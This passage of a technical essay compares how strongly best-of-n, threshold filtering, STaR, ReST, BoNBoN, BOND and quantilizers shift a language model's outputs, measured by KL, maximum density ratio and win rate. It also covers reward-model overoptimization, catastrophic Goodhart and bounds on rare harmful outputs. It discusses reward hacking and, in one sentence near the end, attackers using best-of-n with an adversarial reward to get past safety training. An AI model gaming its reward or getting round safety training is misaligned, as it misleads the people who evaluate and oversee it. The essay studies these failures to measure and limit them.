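The reference policy also changed between versions. Through V3, the team selected only from samples of the previous version. V3 was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines, so the team trained later versions on top answers from all earlier versions. This training data therefore comes from several models, and a KL measured against only the latest one could be large for the older answers.

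The other two changes affect the total over several rounds. The team used the best reward model available at each stage, so not all rounds used the same one. They also had to readjust the temperature as training progressed. For a chat model trained with reinforcement learning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was 1.2 to 1.3. In the toy model with two options per token, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 shifts the distribution of 200-token answers by about 0.7 nats before any selection.

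### One target, three kinds of loss

BoNBoN, variational best-of-n and BOND all train a student towards the best-of-n distribution, so that one sample from the student can replace n samples and a reward model. With n = 8 and no ties, all three have the same target, which is 1.20 nats from the base policy and has a maximum probability ratio of 8 to it. They differ in how their losses measure the student's distance from that target.

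One option is to minimize KL(best-of-n‖student), which means ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. The other is to minimize the divergence in the opposite direction. Substituting the density ratio n·F^(n−1) gives

KL(student‖best-of-n) = KL(student‖base) − log n − (n−1) · (average of log F over the student's outputs)

Minimizing this is reinforcement learning with log F as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/(n−1), which is 0.14 for n = 8. Sessa and colleagues derive this connection and note that n therefore sets the strength of the penalty. They also point out that the logarithm rewards the student more for avoiding bad outputs than for finding very good ones.

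The two directions of KL divergence penalize mistakes differently. Suppose a student matches best-of-8 except that it spends 1% of its probability on outputs near the 10th percentile, to which the base policy also gives 1%. Best-of-8 makes those outputs less than a millionth as likely as the base policy does. The mistake adds 0.13 nats to KL(student‖best-of-8) but only 0.01 nats to KL(best-of-8‖student). If the student instead never writes some of the good outputs, KL(student‖best-of-8) rises only a little, while KL(best-of-8‖student) becomes infinite.

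Variational best-of-n, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), minimizes only KL(student‖best-of-n). Sessa and colleagues, who describe its formalization as identical to their own, combine both directions of the KL divergence. Either method would give the same student if it could match the best-of-n distribution exactly, but a real student trained only on KL(student‖best-of-n) is more likely to lose variety than to keep producing bad outputs.

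### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* combines fine-tuning on the winners with a second term that also uses the lowest-scoring of the n outputs. For each output, let h be the log of its probability under the student divided by its probability under the base policy. The second term is

( h(best) − h(worst) − c )², with c = (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

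The constant c is the average gap in log density ratio between the best and worst of n samples under the true best-of-n distribution. This log ratio is log n + (n−1)·log F. Over the n samples, log F averages −1/n for the best output and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. These averages differ by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1), and multiplying by n−1 gives c. For n = 8, c is 18.2 nats, so the probability of the best output relative to the worst should rise by a factor of about 80 million. Most of this comes from making bad outputs rarer, since no output can become more than 8 times as likely.

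Matching the average gap does not uniquely determine the best-of-n distribution. For n = 2, the distribution that minimizes the second term is the base policy multiplied by exp(2F) and rescaled. It has a KL of 0.15 nats and beats the base policy 65.7% of the time, compared with 0.19 nats and 66.7% for best-of-2. The term also depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so the student can satisfy it by making both outputs less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls by a larger factor. In practice the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Fine-tuning on the winners prevents this, and the paper sets the weight of the fine-tuning term to 0.005 so that the two terms contribute about equally to the loss.

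The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on dialogue and summarization, with n from 2 to 8. The same off-the-shelf reward model was used to rank the training samples and compute the win rates. Fine-tuning on the winners alone only marginally improved on the base policy. The combined loss did much better with the same kind of samples. In one comparison on dialogue, the BoNBoN student for n = 8 beat the base policy about 85% of the time, close to the 8/9, or 88.9%, expected from best-of-8 itself. The filter's KL is 1.20 nats for both students, so it can't explain why one improved much more than the other.

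The paper plots the students' estimated KL against their win rates. The win rate alone also sets a lower limit on the KL. Without ties, the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL is the base policy multiplied by exp(tF) and rescaled, where a larger t means stronger selection. Its win rate w and KL are

w = 1/(1 − e^(−t)) − 1/t

KL = t·w − log( (e^t − 1)/t )

A win rate of 85% requires t ≈ 6.6, which gives a KL of 0.90 nats, so the BoNBoN student must have moved at least that far from the base policy. It may have moved much farther, because changes that don't affect the score add to the KL without raising the win rate. Best-of-n is never more than one percentage point below the highest possible win rate for its KL, and the gap is largest at n = 2.

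### BOND: both directions and a growing n

Sessa and colleagues minimize a weighted average of the two divergences, known as the *Jeffreys divergence*. They use fine-tuning for the part that compares the student with the winners. For the other part they use reinforcement learning, which requires an estimate of F that they get by comparing each output with 16 samples from the base policy. On a summarization task with n = 4, 8 and 16, equal weights kept both divergences low, while training on either one alone left the other higher.

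A large n makes the target expensive to sample and sensitive to errors in F, which enters as a power of n−1. BOND can avoid this by distilling a small n repeatedly. It trains the student towards best-of-n of an *anchor*, a copy of the policy that starts as the base policy. Then it replaces the anchor with the student and continues. Since best-of-n applied M times equals best-of-n^M, a perfect student's effective n grows exponentially with the number of anchor updates:

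| Distillation steps with n = 2 | Effective n | KL from the base policy (nats) | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.20 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.17 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 1,024 |

After the first few steps, each additional step adds about 0.69 nats. The selection in every step is equally mild, but the number of steps matters more than n, so a developer who looks only at n = 2 could badly underestimate the total. In the experiments, reward levelled off early when the target was fixed at best-of-4, 8 or 16, but kept rising when the distillation step was repeated.

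The practical algorithm, J-BOND, uses n = 2, with one sample from the student and two from the anchor. Two samples are too few to estimate F, so it replaces the reward log F with −log 16 if the student's output scores below both anchor samples, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is −log 16 · (1−F)², which equals log F at the median but penalizes the worst outputs less. If the reinforcement-learning part reached its optimum, the KL from the anchor would be 0.21 nats, close to the 0.19 of best-of-2.

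J-BOND moves its anchor gradually. In one setting, each training step moves the anchor's weights 2% of the way towards the student's, which Sessa and colleagues compare to replacing the anchor every 50 steps. If the student reached its target within each 50-step period, 1,000 steps would give an effective n of about a million and a KL of 12.9 nats. Real students may fall far short of these targets, so the step count doesn't determine the KL.

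Sessa and colleagues plot the measured KL of Gemma 7B, an open Google model, during J-BOND training and describe its growth as stable and linear, as the theory predicts for a steadily doubling n. KL also depends on how the anchor is updated. A gradually moving anchor produced the same reward as one replaced every 50 steps, but with much lower KL. The extra KL with the replaced anchor reflects changes that didn't raise the reward. Google used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1, so the difference matters outside experiments.

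A developer can estimate the effective n without counting steps. If F is the base policy's reward CDF, best-of-n winners have an average log F of −1/n, so a student whose outputs average −0.05 matches best-of-20 on this measure. The student's KL must be at least 2.05 nats, the KL of best-of-20, because no other distribution reaches that average with a lower KL. If the measured KL is 10 nats, most of it came from something other than selection. With only a few dozen base samples per prompt, the estimate of F is too coarse to identify an effective n in the hundreds.

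### A procedure for comparing methods

The same steps work for every method in this comparison:

1. Choose one round and identify the model that wrote its samples, including the temperature. If the samples came from several models or from people, treat each source separately.
2. Count the outputs sampled and the outputs kept, including every discard that depends on the output. The kept fraction f gives an upper limit of log(1/f) on the pooled KL and 1/f on the maximum ratio, provided every prompt received the same number of samples.
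3. Calculate the KL from the rule. For a fixed threshold or a correctness check, it is log(1/α). For best-of-n, use the formula if ties are rare and the calculation by grade if they are common. If some counts are missing, find the smallest and largest values that fit the published ones.
4. Compare the prompt mix before and after filtering, and report the shift separately.
5. Give the number of rounds, and don't add up their KLs.
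6. Measure the final student against the original model on a stated set of prompts.

The table gives the results of these steps for one round of each method. R marks a reported figure, C a figure computed from published ones, and U a figure that is neither given in the method's published accounts nor computable from them. The values for STaR and ReST-EM are for the first round and come from the calculations in the previous section. The filter KL is the pooled KL.

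| Method | Fraction kept | Filter KL (nats) | Maximum ratio | Shift over prompts (nats) | Rounds | Student KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, CommonsenseQA, no hints | 37% (C) | 1.01 (C) | 2.7 (C) | 1.01 (C) | several (R) | U |
| ReST-EM, MATH | 2–21% (C) | 0.41–3.87 (C) | 1.5–48 (C) | at least 0.41 (C) | 3 (R) | U |
| ReST, threshold 0.99 | at most 71% (C) | at least 0.35 (C) | at least 1.4 (C) | U | 1 or 2 (R) | U |
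| ReST, 90th percentile | 10% (R) | 2.0 (C) | 10 (C) | 0 (C) | U | U |
| Llama 2, if K is 10 to 100 | 1–10% (C) | 1.40–3.62 (C) | 10–100 (C) | 0 (C) | 4, then PPO added (R) | U |
| BoNBoN, n = 8 | 12.5% (C) | 1.20 (C) | 8 (C) | 0 (C) | 1 (R) | at least 0.9 (C) |

The figures for STaR are relative to greedy decoding, and its kept fraction is GPT-J's accuracy on held-out questions. The figures in the first ReST row are relative to the mixture of model and human translations. The Llama 2 row covers selection from the 70-billion-parameter model and leaves out the answers that later versions reused.

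### Which rankings hold

Percentile ReST selects harder than BoNBoN with n = 8, which selects harder than STaR on CommonsenseQA, whether measured by fraction kept, filter KL or maximum ratio. Llama 2 also selects harder than STaR by all three measures if K was at least 7. That is likely given the sample counts Touvron and colleagues discuss, but they don't confirm it.

The order applies to these runs, not to the methods in general. STaR's first round on GSM8K, where GPT-J solved only about 3% of the problems, has a pooled KL of 3.47 nats and a maximum ratio of 32, which puts it above both BoNBoN and percentile ReST. The difficulty of the dataset can affect selection strength more than the choice of algorithm does, especially for a correctness filter, whose strength depends on the pass rate. The maximum possible strength of a best-of-n method depends only on n, which its developers choose,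 so it is the same on every dataset.

Whether Llama 2 or percentile ReST selects harder can depend on the measure. At K = 10, both keep a tenth of their samples and have a maximum ratio of 10, but percentile ReST has the higher KL, 2.0 nats against 1.40. For K from 11 to 19, Llama 2 has the higher maximum ratio but still the lower KL. It selects harder by both measures only from about K = 20. For rare failures, the maximum ratio is the better measure, while comparing the filters with a reinforcement-learning run requires the KL.

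STaR's rank also depends on whether the KL includes the shift over prompts. All of STaR's KL comes from that shift, whereas all of the KL for percentile ReST, Llama 2 and BoNBoN comes from choosing among answers. STaR would therefore rank last, even on GSM8K, if we compared only how strongly each method favours some answers over others.

ReST-EM and ReST with a fixed threshold cannot be ranked, because their possible values overlap with those of every other row. The rough guess of 1.0 to 1.2 nats for ReST-EM, based on its test accuracy, would put it about level with STaR and BoNBoN. For ReST, the share of translations that scored above 0.99 would replace the lower limit with an exact pooled KL. Both teams must have had the counts of accepted samples when they built their training sets.

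The table can't be used to rank the methods by how far their trained models moved. Only the BoNBoN row gives a figure for the student, and that figure is a lower bound. The filter KLs can't substitute for the missing figures, because two students trained on the same best-of-8 distribution had very different win rates.

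## What equal KL does and does not tell you

Two filters with the same KL can have different win rates and maximum ratios. Best-of-4 and a threshold filter that keeps the top 52.9% of outputs both have a KL of 0.636 nats. If scores never tie, best-of-4 wins 80% of comparisons with a fresh output from the base policy, and the threshold filter wins 73.5%. The maximum ratio is 4 for best-of-4 and 1.89 for the threshold filter.

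### Win rates at equal KL

Without ties, an output with score quantile F beats a fresh output from the base policy with probability F. The win rate is therefore the average of F over the kept outputs. For a threshold filter, this average is the 1 − α/2 given earlier. For best-of-n it is

∫₀¹ u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1)

Counting gives the same answer. The fresh output and the n candidates are each equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n loses only if the fresh output scores highest, which happens with probability 1/(n+1), so it wins with probability n/(n+1). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that this is an upper bound when there are ties.

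The threshold filter wins less often because it multiplies the probability of every output above its cut-off by the same factor. That factor is 1.89 at both the 48th and the 99th percentile, whereas best-of-4 multiplies the probability by 0.44 at the 48th and by 3.88 at the 99th. The table adds two other rules with the same KL.

| Rule (KL of 0.636 nats) | Win rate | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|
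| Threshold filter, top 52.9% | 73.5% | 1.89 |
| Best-of-4 | 80.0% | 4 |
| Base policy multiplied by exp(4.92·F) | 80.4% | 4.95 |
| Best-of-64 for a random 37% of outputs, no selection for the rest | 68% | 24 |

The third rule has the highest win rate possible at this KL, and best-of-4 is within half a percentage point of it. Best-of-Poisson, a variant from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), draws one output plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones and keeps the best. With an average of 3.8 extra draws, its KL is also about 0.636 nats, and its win rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the maximum.

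The last rule does worse than best-of-4 on both measures, with a lower win rate and six times the maximum ratio. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) considers mixtures of this kind. It also warns that a KL inside the range where a prediction has been checked is necessary but not sufficient for relying on that prediction, because rules with equal KL can produce different gains.

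In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, best-of-n also does better than the threshold filter at equal KL. One example is a model whose three outputs have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, from worst to best. A threshold filter that drops the worst output has a KL of 0.357 nats and wins 65% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Best-of-3 wins 68% with a KL of 0.315 nats. In a second example, where every output is rare, best-of-n again comes close to the best possible trade-off and beats the threshold filter.

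These differences disappear when the score is a correctness check. Suppose two filters raise the pass rate on the same prompt without changing the relative probabilities among correct answers or among wrong answers. If their KL is equal, they have the same new pass rate, and therefore the same win rate and maximum ratio. Equal KL is ambiguous only when scores have more than two levels or a filter also favors some correct answers over others.

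### Equal kept fraction and equal win rate

Best-of-4 keeps a quarter of its samples. A threshold filter that also keeps a quarter has the same maximum ratio of 4, but its KL is 1.386 nats instead of 0.636, and its win rate is 87.5% instead of 80%. The threshold filter never keeps an output from the bottom three quarters, whereas best-of-4 does when all four draws fall there, which happens 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

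The threshold filter therefore performs better for the same average number of samples. If it samples until an output passes and takes n draws on average, it loses 1/(2n) of its comparisons. Best-of-n loses 1/(n+1), which is nearly twice as many when n is large. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* also finds that best-of-n gives more reward per nat, while the threshold filter gives more reward per unit of compute.

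A threshold filter has to keep the top 40% of samples to match best-of-4's win rate of 80%. It then needs 2.5 draws on average instead of 4, and its maximum ratio is 2.5 instead of 4, but its KL is worse, at 0.916 nats. A developer comparing the two by KL would therefore choose best-of-4, even though the threshold filter's lower maximum ratio makes it the better choice for someone worried about rare failures.

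### Reinforcement learning spends more KL for the same effect

These comparisons assume that the scorer is right about which output is better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when it isn't, and compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

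The gold score first rose and then fell as the KL grew. With d as the square root of the KL, the following curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it held at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

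Exceeding the KL where the gold score peaks by the same factor loses more of the gain for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, because their curves have different shapes. The formulas imply that at twice the peak KL, best-of-n keeps 83% of its peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps 92%. Best-of-n loses the whole gain at 4 times the peak KL, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

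Reinforcement learning also took far more KL than best-of-n to improve the gold score and to start lowering it. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change in the policy may be unrelated to the reward.

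"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and later reached a higher gold peak. KL worked well for comparisons within one method. For example, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL.

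Hilton and Gao had already cautioned in their OpenAI post that "not all nats are equal", meaning that best-of-n achieves more per nat when the KL is small but requires too much compute when it is large.

Later work has mostly supported the finding about efficiency. Aminian and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which best-of-n often achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The theory helps explain why, since best-of-n's win rate is close to the highest possible for its KL.

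The finding applies to best-of-n used to choose outputs, not to models trained on those outputs, which can move much farther from the original model in KL than the selection did. The 2022 experiments also used only one reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, mostly with default settings and no explicit KL penalty, so the size of the gap may not be the same for current methods.

### A one-in-a-million output

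Suppose the base policy produces a harmful output once in a million samples. Best-of-4 can return a harmful output only if at least one of its four draws is harmful, which has probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁴, or just under four in a million. This limit holds even if the reward model scores harmful outputs above everything else.

A KL of 0.636 nats gives a much weaker limit. Let q be the probability of a harmful output after selection. Sorting outputs into harmful and harmless can't raise the KL, so q must satisfy

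q · log(q/10⁻⁶) + (1−q) · log((1−q)/(1−10⁻⁶)) ≤ 0.636

The largest q that satisfies this is 6.3%. At that point the first term is 0.063 × 11.05, or 0.70 nats, and the second is −0.06. One distribution that reaches this limit is the base policy with harmful outputs made 63,000 times as common and all other outputs made 6.3% rarer. A tester who read ten of its outputs would have about an even chance of seeing no harmful ones.

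| KL (nats) | Threshold filter | Best-of-n | Any distribution with this KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.636 | 1.9 in a million | 4 in a million (n = 4) | 6.3% |
| 3.175 | 24 in a million | 64 in a million (n = 64) | 27% |
| 10.0 | 2.2% | 6% (n = 60,000) | 76% |

The two limits also depend differently on how rare the harm is. If the base policy produces the harmful output once in a billion samples, best-of-4 produces it at most four times in a billion. The limit from KL alone falls only from 6.3% to 3.9%, because KL depends on the logarithm of the density ratio.

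A filter with a KL of 0.636 nats could reach the 6.3% only by keeping at most one sample in 63,000. This is because the kept fraction limits how much more common a filter can make harmful outputs, and here they become 63,000 times as common. Reporting the kept fraction with the KL is therefore enough to rule out such an increase for an ordinary filter. A model trained by reinforcement learning has no kept fraction to report, and its KL alone can't rule out the increase.

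### Quantilizers

The limit from the maximum ratio is older than its use for language models. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. It takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. A quantilizer is therefore a threshold filter with α = q.

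Suppose each action y has a cost c(y) that is never negative and that the agent's utility function may have left out. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ new(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ base(y) · c(y)

because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, an agent that samples from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much on average as the trusted distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. The rare-output calculation is the case where harmful outputs cost 1 and all others cost 0.

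Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. If no action may become more than four times as likely, you get the most utility by making the best quarter of actions four times as likely and dropping the rest. The threshold filter therefore gets more utility than best-of-4 when both have a maximum ratio of 4.

One objection to agents that settle for a good enough action is that they might build a maximizer, since a maximizer's results would certainly be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer is a bizarre action under the trusted distribution. But if that distribution reflects people who sometimes hand the task to a powerful optimizer, the quantilizer can do so up to 1/q times as often as they do.

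Taylor's other caveats concern repeated games and cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the limit quickly. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of ten decisions can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Similarly, three rounds of best-of-4 raise the limit on the harmful output from 4 to 64 in a million.

The limit also assumes that the base policy's failure rate is acceptable. If 1% of its outputs are harmful, best-of-64 with a scorer that ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones returns a harmful output 47% of the time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* points out that attackers can use best-of-n with an adversarial reward to get past a model's safety training.

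The limit covers the target distribution but not the student, and testing the student directly takes many samples. To show with 95% confidence that the student produces a harmful output at most four times in a million, a tester would need to sample about 750,000 outputs and find none harmful.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL limit can also fail to control the average error in a reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Let X be the amount by which the reward overstates an output's true quality. For any t > 0, a standard inequality gives

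average of X after selection ≤ ( KL + log(average of e^(tX) under the base policy) ) / t

The error X is *light-tailed* if the average of e^(tX) is finite for some t > 0, and *heavy-tailed* if it is infinite for every t > 0. A small KL therefore limits the average error when the tail is light, but when the tail is heavy, the right-hand side is infinite and KL sets no limit.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² (a heavy tail) or e^(−x) (a light tail). In each row of the table, the new distribution raises the probability of outputs with extreme errors just enough to increase the average reward by at least 10 points.

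| Error of the boosted outputs | Their share after boosting | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| over 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| over 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

The change requires a KL of about 10 nats with the light tail, however it is made, but the KL can be arbitrarily small with the heavy tail. In the last row, 99.999% of outputs are as good as before, so true quality has barely changed even though the average reward has risen a lot. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy earns an arbitrarily high reward but is no more useful than the base model.

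Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. When they searched for extreme outputs in existing reward models, the results were consistent with light tails. They expect that future rewards may be different, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in real-world applications. For example, an agent might be rewarded for money earned, and incomes and asset returns have heavy tails.

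The maximum ratio still limits how far selection can raise the average error when the tail is heavy, as long as that average is finite under the base policy. In the heavy-tailed example, the base average is 2, and no distribution with a maximum ratio of 4 can raise it above 4, the average over the worst quarter of outputs. But this limit doesn't guarantee any benefit. If the highest scores come mostly from large errors, a strict filter selects mainly for errors, whatever its maximum ratio.

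### Coverage, and when best-of-n is optimal

Recent theory measures selection by density ratios instead of KL. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) find in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that when the reward model is imperfect, how close a method can get to a good comparison policy depends on *coverage*. Coverage is how much probability the base policy already gives to the comparison policy's responses. They measure it by the density ratio of the comparison policy to the base policy, either averaged over the comparison policy's responses or at its maximum. A lower ratio means better coverage.

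The average density ratio limits how much selection can magnify the reward model's errors. If the root-mean-square error is ε on the base policy's outputs, the average error after selection is at most ε · √(average density ratio). For best-of-n without ties, the average ratio is n²/(2n−1). With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error is at most 0.15 for best-of-4 and 0.57 for best-of-64. For the threshold filter with the same KL as best-of-4, it is at most 0.14. The distribution that reaches 0.636 nats by raising the probability of the one-in-a-million output has an average ratio of about 4,000. Its limit is 6.3, which is useless because errors on this scale can't exceed 1.

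Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when the maximum ratio of the good policy is small. When only the average ratio is small, best-of-n can be suboptimal for every n. Its shortfall from the good policy then shrinks with ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the best method's shrinks with ε. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce best-of-n's shortfall by a factor of 100 and the best method's by a factor of 1,000. Whichever ratio is small, a large n leads to reward hacking, because best-of-n starts to select rare outputs that the reward model scores far too highly.

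Their alternative penalizes the *chi-squared divergence*, which is based on the average density ratio, so it is much more sensitive than KL to large ratios. It multiplies each output's base probability by (r(y) − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward is the score quantile F and β is 1/2, this multiplier is 2F, which is exactly best-of-2. For larger n the two rules differ, because the chi-squared multiplier rises linearly with F above a cut-off, while the best-of-n multiplier rises as a power of F. In a test on grade-school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the chi-squared method's accuracy held steady.

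*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is more favourable to best-of-n because it takes win rate, rather than average reward, as the goal. It measures the reward model's error by how often the model ranks two base outputs in the wrong order. With this goal and error measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, even when the maximum ratio is large.

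Suppose the reward model misranks 1% of pairs of base outputs. If a filter raises no output's probability by more than a factor of M, the reward model misranks at most M% of pairs that match a kept output with a base output. Best-of-4 has M = 4 and wins 80% of comparisons according to the reward model, so it truly wins at least 76%. Best-of-64 wins 98.5% according to the reward model, but its guaranteed win rate is only 34.5%. The highest guaranteed win rate for best-of-n is 81%, at n = 9. For a threshold filter it is 86%, when the filter keeps the top seventh of outputs.

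To stop reward hacking as n grows, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the top N/M. This is close to a threshold filter that keeps the top 1/M, which Taylor calls a quantilizer. M sets the strength of selection, so extra samples only make the cut-off more accurate. The win rate according to the reward model is within 1/N of 1 − 1/(2M). Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where this stability isn't needed, since a developer has to tune M as carefully as n.

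The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Huang and colleagues find best-of-n lacking in cases where a small set of outputs has large reward errors. Such outputs can change the average reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate, because even a catastrophic answer counts as only one loss. If harmful outputs rise from one to four in a million, the win rate falls by at most 0.0003 percentage points. A proof that best-of-n has the optimal win rate is therefore little reassurance about rare harms, for which the maximum ratio is still the number to check.
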